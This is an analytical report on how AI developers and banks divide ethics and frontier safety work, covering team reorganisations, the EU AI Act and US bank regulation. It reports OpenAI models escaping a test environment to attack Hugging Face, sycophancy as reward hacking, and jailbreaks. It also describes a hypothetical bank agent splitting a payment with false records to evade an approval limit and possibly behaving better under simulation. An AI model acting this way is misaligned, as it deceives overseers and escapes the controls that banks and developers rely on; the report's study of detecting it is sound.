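Governments have broadened the scope of AI safety further. Fearnley and Habli note that the UK's AI Safety Institute, before it became the AI Security Institute, included psychological effects, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. That list overlaps with a responsible AI team's work far more than any company's thresholds do.

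The companies differ most clearly on persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it as a dangerous ability in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework.

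## What happens when one AI company employs both groups?

Companies that build frontier models also employ people who work on bias, misinformation and the effects of chatbots on their users. These people and the frontier safety researchers usually work on separate teams, but their tasks overlap more than the team names suggest. At Google, for example, the staff who tested whether models would help with nuclear and biological weapons belonged to a team called AI responsibility.

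AI developers that employ both groups provide a test of why the division exists. If the groups remain separate under one employer, the type of company can't be the whole cause. Professional training might also contribute, but a developer might instead separate the work because different laws apply to each part, or because an executive wanted a larger department.

### Who did what at Google

Google's arrangements are the easiest to reconstruct. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page that predates the changes of August 2026, describes two councils inside the company's main AI laboratory. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their own research team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, and Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists other safety teams. The responsibility team's work became public mainly through a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo, which Shopifreaks summarises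 in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

| Group | Work before the reorganisation |
|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King) | Reviewing projects against Google's AI principles and advising research and product teams |
| AGI Safety Council (head Shane Legg) | Extreme risks from future systems with human-level general abilities |
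| AGI Safety and Alignment Team (head Rohin Shah) | Misalignment, interpretability, and monitoring of AI agents |
| AI responsibility team (about 90 people) | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies of how chatbots affect users psychologically |
| Mitigations team | Banning accounts, training models to refuse requests, and resisting jailbreaks |

The two councils seem to follow the familiar division, with one covering principles and the other extreme risks, but the responsibility team does work on both sides. Its weapons testing is standard frontier safety work, while its work on the psychological effects of chatbots is closer to academic AI ethics. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mixes the two labels, using "safety" in its headline and "responsibility" in its first sentence.

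Shah and Farquhar's team is easier to classify, since they call it DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. But it relies on other teams. When Google assessed its Gemini 3 Pro model for severe risks, partner teams, which may well have included the responsibility team, supplied the research on manipulation and cyberattacks.

The alignment researchers have also started working with the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, to get their methods into production. They used to avoid Gemini's everyday priorities because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Under Abbott's purity argument, researchers should drift away from such work, so this change is evidence against the argument. Their main reason is still about the future, however. They think today's models resemble the ones that could soon speed up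 AI research, so fixing today's models may help to align the later ones. A responsible AI specialist might fix the same fault for the people using Gemini now.

Shah and Farquhar also favour rough numerical measures of difficult concepts, because these let people make decisions with little effort that once required specialists. They helped the research group Epoch AI build an index that combines many benchmarks, and they use it to decide which models most need assessment. On Abbott's theory, routines like this let an employer hand a profession's work to somebody else. Two years ago their team did much of Google's frontier safety work. By July 2026 the work had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google", and Shah and Farquhar present this as growth rather than a loss of territory.

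Some individuals also combine the two groups' work. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined DeepMind in 2017 and argued in a 2020 paper that the harder part of alignment is deciding who chooses a machine's values. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese summary of a profile, reports that Gabriel describes flattery by chatbots as "social reward hacking", because flattering users is the most efficient way for a model to get their approval. The idea of reward hacking came from safety researchers, and Gabriel used it to explain one way chatbots harm ordinary users. According to Huxiu, the work has influenced how Google trains Gemini. That is hard to check from outside, but it would mean an ethicist had helped address the problem as well as identify it.

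DeepMind tried putting both kinds of work under one leader. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group* describes an organisation led by Anca Dragan, a Berkeley researcher, that dealt with bad medical advice and the amplification of bias as well as the safety of human-level AI. The organisation still had a separate team for human-level AI safety.

### Google's responsibility staff change departments

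Google has moved its responsibility staff several times. A January 2024 article, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, describes the Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. The team was part of the compliance office in the global affairs division. After the team lost its leader, Google restructured it and moved about 90% of its staff to trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse of Google's products. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

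Three months later, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also expected the change to make responsibility and accountability clearer.

In August 2026 Google began to move such staff the other way. On 5 August, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes to DeepMind's leadership. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and that the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several other prominent researchers. Staff in London wondered whether Google was shifting power to its headquarters in California.

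About three weeks after that, Woo reported, citing an internal email, that the responsibility team would move to global affairs, which runs Google's lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES dates the wider reorganisation to early September. Some staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit what they could see of the Gemini teams' work. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes similar fears, including that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

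Pichai's 2024 memo supports the staff on access, because if being close to the model builders helped these teams then, moving away should put them at some disadvantage now. *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous news digest from Daily News, reports that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. That would let the team run tests, but testers also need to know early what the builders have changed and when the next version is due.

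The effect on independence is less clear. Banks deliberately separate model validators from the people who build models, so distance from the Gemini teams could be an advantage. But the new department has its own interests, and a team that lobbies governments about AI would rather not have a colleague's report showing that the company's model helps people make nerve agents. The responsibility team could therefore become more independent of the product side but less independent of the policy side.

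According to the same digest, teams covering model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind. The digest is weak evidence, but if it is right, privacy specialists will work alongside the model builders, while the people who test for weapons risks will report to a policy department. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the division between banks and AI developers.

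### OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, relayed the story on 17 August. An update the next day quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web conceded that it should have sought comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time of the update.

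Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular subjects, such as biological risk. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether these people still form a team, and Constantin's main worry is that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. This worry is only partly convincing, because all three leaders report to Jain. Whether that arrangement is enough depends on how much time a head of safety has to combine their findings.

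The three subjects match the three abilities that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks, so each set of thresholds has its own expert. Some incidents need more than one kind of expert. Weeks before the reorganisation, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cybersecurity specialist would investigate how the models got in, an alignment researcher would investigate why they tried, and somebody has to make sure that both investigations happen and inform each other.

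OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left that month. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reported her departure on 11 August, one of several high-profile exits amid mounting safety concerns. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that Bakalar had lost an argument over ethics, since people leave senior jobs for many reasons.

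### Dismissals at OpenAI and Google

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of placing its own interests above safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was part of his job. The three also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

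Google had a similar conflict with its ethics researchers. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the ethical AI team, was trying to publish a paper on the dangers of large language models. *Google restructuring ethical ai team timnit gebru firing* recounts that Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of Google Research, asked Gebru to retract it. Gebru replied that Google should be more open about how it decides what staff may publish, and was out of the company soon after. Gebru called this a firing, while Google said it had accepted a resignation. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused Mitchell of taking confidential documents.

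Members of the ethical AI team wrote a six-page letter demanding Kacholia's removal from their reporting chain, and Google then put somebody else in charge of them. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021), a Reuters report published in The Star and based on a recording of a staff meeting, says research executives promised that before July they would change how the company reviews its scientists' work.

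At both companies, managers and specialists disagreed about what the specialists could tell outsiders, and managers cited the handling of information as a reason for dismissing someone. It is hard for outsiders to know how far the stated reasons were the real ones, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be unwelcome for raising concerns. The comparison shows that frontier safety researchers are no better protected than ethicists, even though the researchers study risks that their employers describe as enormous. A doctor in a dispute with a hospital can point to duties that a licensing body enforces, but neither of these groups has such a body.

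### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic also combines tests for everyday and catastrophic harms. Its post *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team that tests whether new models will help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The same team checks for bias, for instance by testing whether a person's race or gender changes the model's answers about jobs. Separate researchers at Anthropic work on alignment.

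At both Google and Anthropic, staff who dealt with everyday harms also tested for some of the worst ones, while misalignment had its own specialists, so severity did not decide who did the work. Testing for bias is much like testing for help with a weapon, since in both the tester asks the model questions and judges whether the answers could hurt somebody. Studying what aims a model has acquired in training calls for different methods. Because everyone involved worked at the same type of company, this is some evidence that expertise keeps misalignment research separate.

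Microsoft's best-known reorganisation eliminated its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020, according to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023). Microsoft moved most of them to product teams in October 2022, leaving about seven, and eliminated the team in March 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had added people there and in product teams. Former members of the ethics and society team said that product teams often hadn't known how to apply the office's principles, and that the ethics team's job had been to show them.

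### Dependence on management

In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Rohin Shah argued that knowing what safety work to do is less of a problem than doing it within the competing constraints of a frontier company. Responsible AI staff in ordinary companies have made much the same complaint for years. Shah heads a respected research team at one of the world's richest companies, so a lack of status or technical knowledge can't fully explain the difficulty.

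Managers control computing power and early access to models, which both groups need. Google's responsibility team feared losing early access. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling AI smarter than people. When the company dissolved it in May 2024, its departing co-leader, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Managers also decide whether a warning can delay a product, even at companies where experts review AI launches, as Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) says they do there.

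The groups can gain influence as well as lose it. DeepMind's safety researchers have helped add probes to Gemini that check its internal activity for signs of misuse. Shah and Farquhar say the change was complex and affected much of Google's infrastructure, and they credit the company's safety framework with prompting people to start early. The framework gave managers a reason to approve the work before it was urgent.

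Four companies are too few to show how often any of this happens, and most of the detail comes from two of them. Journalists tend to hear about a reorganisation when somebody is unhappy with it, so teams that cooperate quietly are probably missing from the record. The 2026 changes also don't show that either company now misses more dangers. To find out, somebody would have to compare the faults each company caught before release with those that users or attackers found later, both before and after the change.

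The organisation charts also show little about how staff were trained, which matters most for Abbott's theory. Google's responsibility team may have included chemists and nuclear specialists who tested for weapons risks, and psychologists who studied chatbot users. If so, staff were working on the problems their training had prepared them to see, and only the team's name was misleading. If lawyers and policy staff also ran the weapons tests, sharing an employer had blurred the boundaries between occupations.

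## How well does professional jurisdiction explain the division?

Abbott's theory explains fairly well why specialists in privacy, discrimination law and model validation keep finding the risks they already know how to treat. It explains less well why frontier safety researchers chose misalignment, or why the corporate and frontier groups so rarely argue over it. Four other explanations may fill the gaps: companies at different points in the supply chain can fix different problems, the law gives them different duties, people sincerely disagree about the danger, and groups compete for attention and money.

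To see how the accounts differ, suppose a safety researcher leaves a frontier developer to join a bank's responsible AI team.

| Account | What divides the groups | What the researcher would do at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Training and methods | Test the bank's AI agents for deception, and argue with the model validators over whose job that is |
| Supply chain | What each company can change | Work on data, access and human checks, because the bank can't retrain the model |
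| Law | Duties and penalties | Work on whatever the regulator inspects |
| Disagreement | Beliefs about evidence, timelines and values | Keep giving priority to misalignment until the evidence changed |
| Rivalry | Competition for attention and money | Emphasise whichever risks win a budget |

Nobody seems to have tracked people who make this move, so the evidence is indirect. Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, a bank may ignore misalignment both because it can't retrain the model and because no examiner asks about it.

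### What each company can change

According to the supply-chain account, the division is efficient. If a thousand banks use the same frontier model and its training has led it to invent explanations, the developer can fix the fault once for all of them. The banks know their own applicants and can change the pass mark on a hiring screen, which the developer can't do.

The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes providers from deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is therefore both.

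The supply chain explains why a bank doesn't try to fix misalignment, but not why the bank doesn't look for it. Only the bank can check an agent's explanations against the bank's ledger, so in an efficient division of labor it would search for false explanations and report them to the developer. But privacy officers' and validators' methods give them no reason to search. Abbott's theory explains this better because it concerns what people's training leads them to notice.

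The supply chain account also has trouble explaining why Google and Anthropic keep misalignment research apart from tests for bias and weapons. A company that both builds a model and sells it to the public can change almost anything about it, so its position in the supply chain gives it no reason to separate this work. Specialists may work better in their own teams, but that explanation is based on expertise.

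### Two sets of duties in European law

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring credit and marking exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market.

| | High-risk AI systems | Models with systemic risk |
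|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers and deployers | Makers of the models |
| Main duties | Providers must look for and correct bias. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. | Test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from cyberattack |
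| When the rules apply | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the deployers' duties, and Article 55 sets out the model makers' duties. According to VDE, a German engineering association, banks and insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights if they use high-risk systems to check creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

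The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

Makers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The chairs who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. The chapter's official text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), specifies four systemic risks:

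- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it is misaligned, deceptive or power-seeking.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

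CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that model makers must always assess these four and should also look for others. The others can include a responsible AI team's usual concerns. The chapter directs signatories to consider privacy and non-discrimination, and it lists discriminatory bias alongside misalignment as a possible source of systemic risk. The reporting rules are just as broad, giving a developer five days to report that a model has copied itself out of secure storage and 15 days to report that a model has contributed to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

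Someone who had read only the Act could predict much of each group's daily work. But the Act can't have created the division, because Randstad's legal and data protection staff were already worried about machine learning in 2018, and the Act's high-risk rules still don't apply. Older rules on privacy, hiring and bank models could have shaped the corporate teams. No law explains how the frontier group began, since organised research on misalignment dates from around 2000.

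The legal account is also hard to separate from Abbott's, because he counted legislatures among the audiences for a profession's claim to jurisdiction. Independent experts drafted the Code, and most of the four risks it covers resemble dangers that AI companies were already tracking. The Code may therefore have recorded an existing division of work.

Manipulation is a partial exception, because Google DeepMind added a threshold for it two months after the Code came out in July 2025. The timing suggests that the Code can change what safety researchers measure, although DeepMind may have planned the threshold anyway.

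### Disagreement about the danger

If honest disagreement divides the groups, people's beliefs about AI should predict what they work on. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the central question is whether AI poses a real existential risk. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argues that it does:

1. People can build machines far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, and it would be strange if that search had found the best possible design.
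2. This may happen soon. The most ambitious forecast of 2020 had a median date three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were below ten years.
3. Such a machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and most goals give a machine reasons to resist shutdown and acquire resources.

The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, calls the risk a "ghost story". Anyone who agrees with her has good reason to spend the money on present harms.

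If timelines were the main disagreement, the groups should have drawn closer as forecasts shortened. The conference papers from 2020 to 2025 show little mixing between the groups, but this is weak evidence because the figures combine all six years and so can't show whether mixing increased. Ethics researchers may also doubt the shorter forecasts.

Different values may also help cause the division. Many safety researchers appeal to the interests of future generations. Häggström still accepts that argument but now thinks it is an unhelpful way to persuade ethicists. If AI could kill people alive today within a few years, nobody needs a theory about future generations to want to prevent it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and recommends a coordinated approach to avoid "inefficient specialisation".

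Beliefs about AI risk best explain how safety research began, since its founders had no law requiring the work, no customers and poor career prospects. Such beliefs explain corporate teams less well. A privacy officer at a bank can think an AI takeover is likely and still spend the week on impact assessments because the job requires them.

### Competition for attention and money

Some AI ethicists argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Häggström replies that this assumes a fixed pool of attention and money. If safety research gains $10 million and the total for safety and ethics stays the same, ethics loses $10 million. But if alarm about AI adds $12 million to that total, safety can gain the same $10 million and ethics still gains $2 million.

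Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public concern. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause outcomes such as existential and immediate harms, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

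The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though Hoes and Gilardi could not rule out chance for the second increase after correcting for the number of tests. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

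One result supports the ethicists. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051). In the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect unlikely, at least from reading a few headlines, but they do not rule out a small one.

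Critics can also reply that Hoes and Gilardi surveyed members of the public, so their results can't show whether talk of extinction changes what funders pay for or what regulators work on. A voter can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a regulator with ten vacancies has to decide which specialists to hire.

European law does not clearly show such a choice. Its rules for the most advanced models now apply, while those for hiring and credit systems do not apply until December 2027, but the official reasons for the delay are practical. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. The amendment that delayed these rules also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, a harm that is already happening.

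*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that existential talk could distract from current harms if it concerned only abstract future systems and explicitly played those harms down. But it argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment that critics attribute to such talk. Extinction may not compete well for public attention anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, while concern rises when messages mention jobs, relationships and mental health. Safety campaigners may therefore gain more by borrowing the ethicists' subjects than by displacing them.

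In the 2026 version of the chapter, Häggström concludes that the perceived conflict rests "mostly on misunderstandings". He argues that ethicists and safety researchers should unite against accelerationists, who want AI companies to race ahead with little regulation. The two groups also share a technical problem. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had tricked it into producing both racist slurs and drug recipes, because its developer couldn't fully control it.

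Häggström, who acknowledges working mostly on the safety side, finds that demands for the other group to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly found attempts to discredit safety in ethics papers more than four times as often as attempts to discredit ethics in safety papers.

Häggström is probably right about most of the money. Donors with roots in effective altruism wouldn't have paid for many bias audits if they hadn't funded safety work, and a bank's responsible AI team competes for its budget with the bank's other departments. Competition does occur where one manager controls a fixed budget, as at an AI developer that has to divide its computing power between teams. It can also occur inside a regulator. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and its whole team working on the Act to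 200. If the Commission expands only the safety unit, the rest of the team will have to manage with its current staff.

### Whether Abbott's theory applies

Neither group has a licence, a compulsory qualification or a settled body of knowledge, but Abbott's test is whether an occupation can use abstract knowledge to take over new kinds of work.

Frontier safety researchers fit the idea of professional jurisdiction fairly well, because they have extended their ideas about reward from a cleaning robot to language models and agents. Their weakness is that they have no reliable treatment for misalignment. The Code has also taken a small step towards defining who is qualified to evaluate models. It suggests that evaluators should have a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. A privacy officer with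 a certificate in AI governance would rarely meet these criteria for testing loss of control.

A responsible AI team combines several older occupations, including lawyers, privacy officers and validators. Abbott's theory applies better to those occupations than to the team as a whole. It predicts that they will compete over AI governance, and they do. Privacy professionals in particular have claimed much of the work.

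The theory explains the gap between corporate staff and frontier researchers less well. Under the theory, competing professions make rival claims, but Troester-Falk's plan for privacy teams doesn't mention misalignment, even as somebody else's job. This omission suggests that the two groups aren't competing, at least so far.

Abbott's definition of a profession also makes his theory hard to disprove. He wrote, "My theory of professional development thus creates my definition of professions." If an occupation fails to take over new work, a defender of the theory can say that it was never a profession.

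Prediction is also difficult because the full theory, which *The system of professions* calls "baroque", has many variables and no formula for weighing them. It can suggest where professions will compete but not which will win. Suppose privacy officers, security engineers and model validators all claim the supervision of AI agents. Abbott's theory could explain a win for the engineers by their knowledge of attackers, or a win for the privacy officers by their existing review procedure. Either explanation would sound convincing afterwards, but it would not have helped a bank decide whom to hire.

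### Explaining a belief and judging it

Explaining why people hold a view doesn't show that the view is false. Surgeons gain status and income from the belief that surgery works, and surgery often does work. Safety researchers' warnings about misalignment may likewise be correct even if the researchers gain influence from them. The same is true of privacy officers and their warnings about data breaches.

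Häggström makes a similar complaint, of "grievance archaeology", about Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace AI safety and accelerationism to a common group of futurist movements and connect those movements with eugenics and racism. Yet in the same chapter, Häggström speculates that ethicists dismiss existential risk partly out of habit, after years of opening talks with jokes about science fiction, and partly because of their politics. Häggström labels this as speculation and rightly puts it after the argument that the risk is real, but it does nothing to strengthen that argument.

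Explanations of this kind can still affect how much weight to give expert agreement. If an organisation mostly hires people who already think AI could destroy humanity, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The same applies to a bank that hires only privacy lawyers, who then agree that privacy is the main risk. In both cases, an outsider would learn more from the arguments and test results than from counting who agrees.

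### Evidence that would separate the accounts

In interviews by Rismani and colleagues, engineers and social scientists preferred different remedies even though they worked in the same industry, often at the same company. This is evidence for training, rather than the supply chain or the law, as an explanation of the division, though the two groups differed more clearly about remedies than about which risks mattered.

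Comparing bias testing in the United States and Europe could now help test the legal account. In Europe, the 2026 amendment extends to deployers permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. The US federal government is meanwhile withdrawing its support for disparate-impact rules. If law drives the work, European deployers should test more, and American companies that face no state or city audit requirement should test less. Discrimination specialists should keep testing in both places if their training drives it. Researchers would need to follow individual specialists, because a company that lost interest in bias might dismiss them.

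Researchers could test the role of belief by surveying both groups about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might happen, then checking whether people who change their minds also change their work. They could test the role of rivalry between the groups by tracking staff and computing budgets at one developer for several years to see whether growth in one group comes with cuts in the other.

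The supply-chain account and Abbott's theory predict different outcomes when a bank starts training its own models. The supply-chain account implies that the bank's existing staff will start working on misalignment, because the bank can now change how a model learns. Abbott's theory implies that they will treat the new model as another source of privacy breaches, bias and estimation error until someone with different professional training joins them.

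## Who is responsible when a bank deploys an AI agent?

A US bank answers to its regulators for what its AI agents do, even if another company built the model. Responsibility inside the bank is much less clear. Several departments can limit the damage an agent does, but none clearly has the job of finding out why it did something nobody authorised.

### Four payments of $45,000

Suppose the bank now lets its agent pay invoices as well as match payments to them. The agent runs on a frontier model that the bank buys from a developer. It may pay any invoice up to $50,000 that matches an order, but a manager must approve anything larger. An invoice for $180,000 falls due while the manager is away. The agent pays it in four instalments of $45,000 and records each as payment for a partial delivery.

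The supplier is real and the bank owes the money, so nobody complains. But the agent evaded the approval limit by making false records. The manager's approval is meant to catch forged invoices, and the next large invoice may be forged.

The case is invented, but banks may be moving towards it. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the bank regulator OCC, reports that banks mostly use generative and agentic AI for productivity and customer service. The OCC added that banks may consider using it for "material financial decisions".

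Each department would probably see a different part of the event.

| Who | What they would see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy officer | The agent used supplier data for its stated purpose | Limit which records the agent can read |
| Model validators | Four payments to a supplier the bank owed | Test the agent on invoices above its limit |
| Security staff | A valid login and no intruder | Cap the total the agent can pay one supplier in a day |
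| Vendor managers | A contract the developer has not broken | Negotiate notice of model changes and help with incidents |
| Internal auditors | Four payments just below the limit on one afternoon | Report the failure to the board and check that somebody fixes it |
| The developer | Perhaps nothing, if it can't read the bank's records | Retrain the model for every customer |

Internal auditors have the best chance of noticing that an agent has split a payment to stay under an approval limit, because dishonest employees do the same. A standard audit test is to look for several payments to one supplier that each fall just below the limit. The test uses payment records rather than the agent's explanation, so it works whatever the agent's reasons were. But an audit may come months after the payments, and auditors mostly look for tricks that people have already tried.

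The auditors would probably report a failed control, because the payment system should have added the four payments together. Security staff could then cap the daily total, which is a good fix, and the bank would close the case. Nobody would have asked whether the agent also looks for ways around its other limits, or whether the same model does so when it prepares loan files in another department.

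Model validators could test the agent in situations that tempt it to break a rule. Suppose one invoice in 50 exceeds the limit while the manager is away, and the agent splits the payment in one of every 200 such cases. That is one invoice in 10,000, so validators would have to check about 30,000 ordinary invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If they simulated only invoices over the limit with the manager away, they would need about 600 trials. But somebody has to think of the situation first, and the estimate of 600 doesn't hold if the agent behaves better when it recognises a simulation.

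The developer may never hear about the case. Even with the bank's records, it might see only four ordinary payments, because it doesn't know the bank's approval limits. Vendor managers could negotiate a contract that requires the bank to report such incidents and the developer to investigate them. A very large bank might get those terms, while a small one buying the same model probably has to accept the standard contract.

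The privacy officer has the least to go on, although privacy departments often lead a company's AI governance.

### What federal regulators have told banks

US regulators have so far avoided telling banks who should do this work. On 17 April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk and left out generative and agentic AI. The OCC explained that these models were excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Examiners won't criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance, even on the models it does cover. Validators who wanted responsibility for the payments agent therefore lost the document that best supported their claim.

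Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the exclusion doesn't relieve banks of the risk. A footnote in the guidance seems to support this. As quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the vendor Roval AI, the footnote leaves the controls for excluded tools to each bank's own risk management and governance.

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old approach suited language models badly and slowed careful use of them, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, and banks will have no agreed standard on which to base their answers. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the 2011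 guidance was really a rule. Banks may therefore doubt how voluntary the new version is.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". In May, Goodwin saw the plan as a sign that formal guidance would follow. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had separately called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future". The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

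Meanwhile, regulators have begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Sources quoted in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said regulators wanted to understand how banks used AI and were not yet prescriptive.

By October, regulators' questions had moved closer to safety researchers' concerns. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Some of the article's sources feared that rogue agents or cyberattacks could undermine global financial stability. However, a bank could answer the question about control by describing its payment limits without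 having tested whether an agent tries to evade them.

The agencies have been clearer about suppliers. On 11 September they proposed new guidance on third-party risk, with comments due by 16 November. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when performing regulated banking activities. A bank that buys a payments agent therefore couldn't count on its regulator to hold the seller responsible instead.

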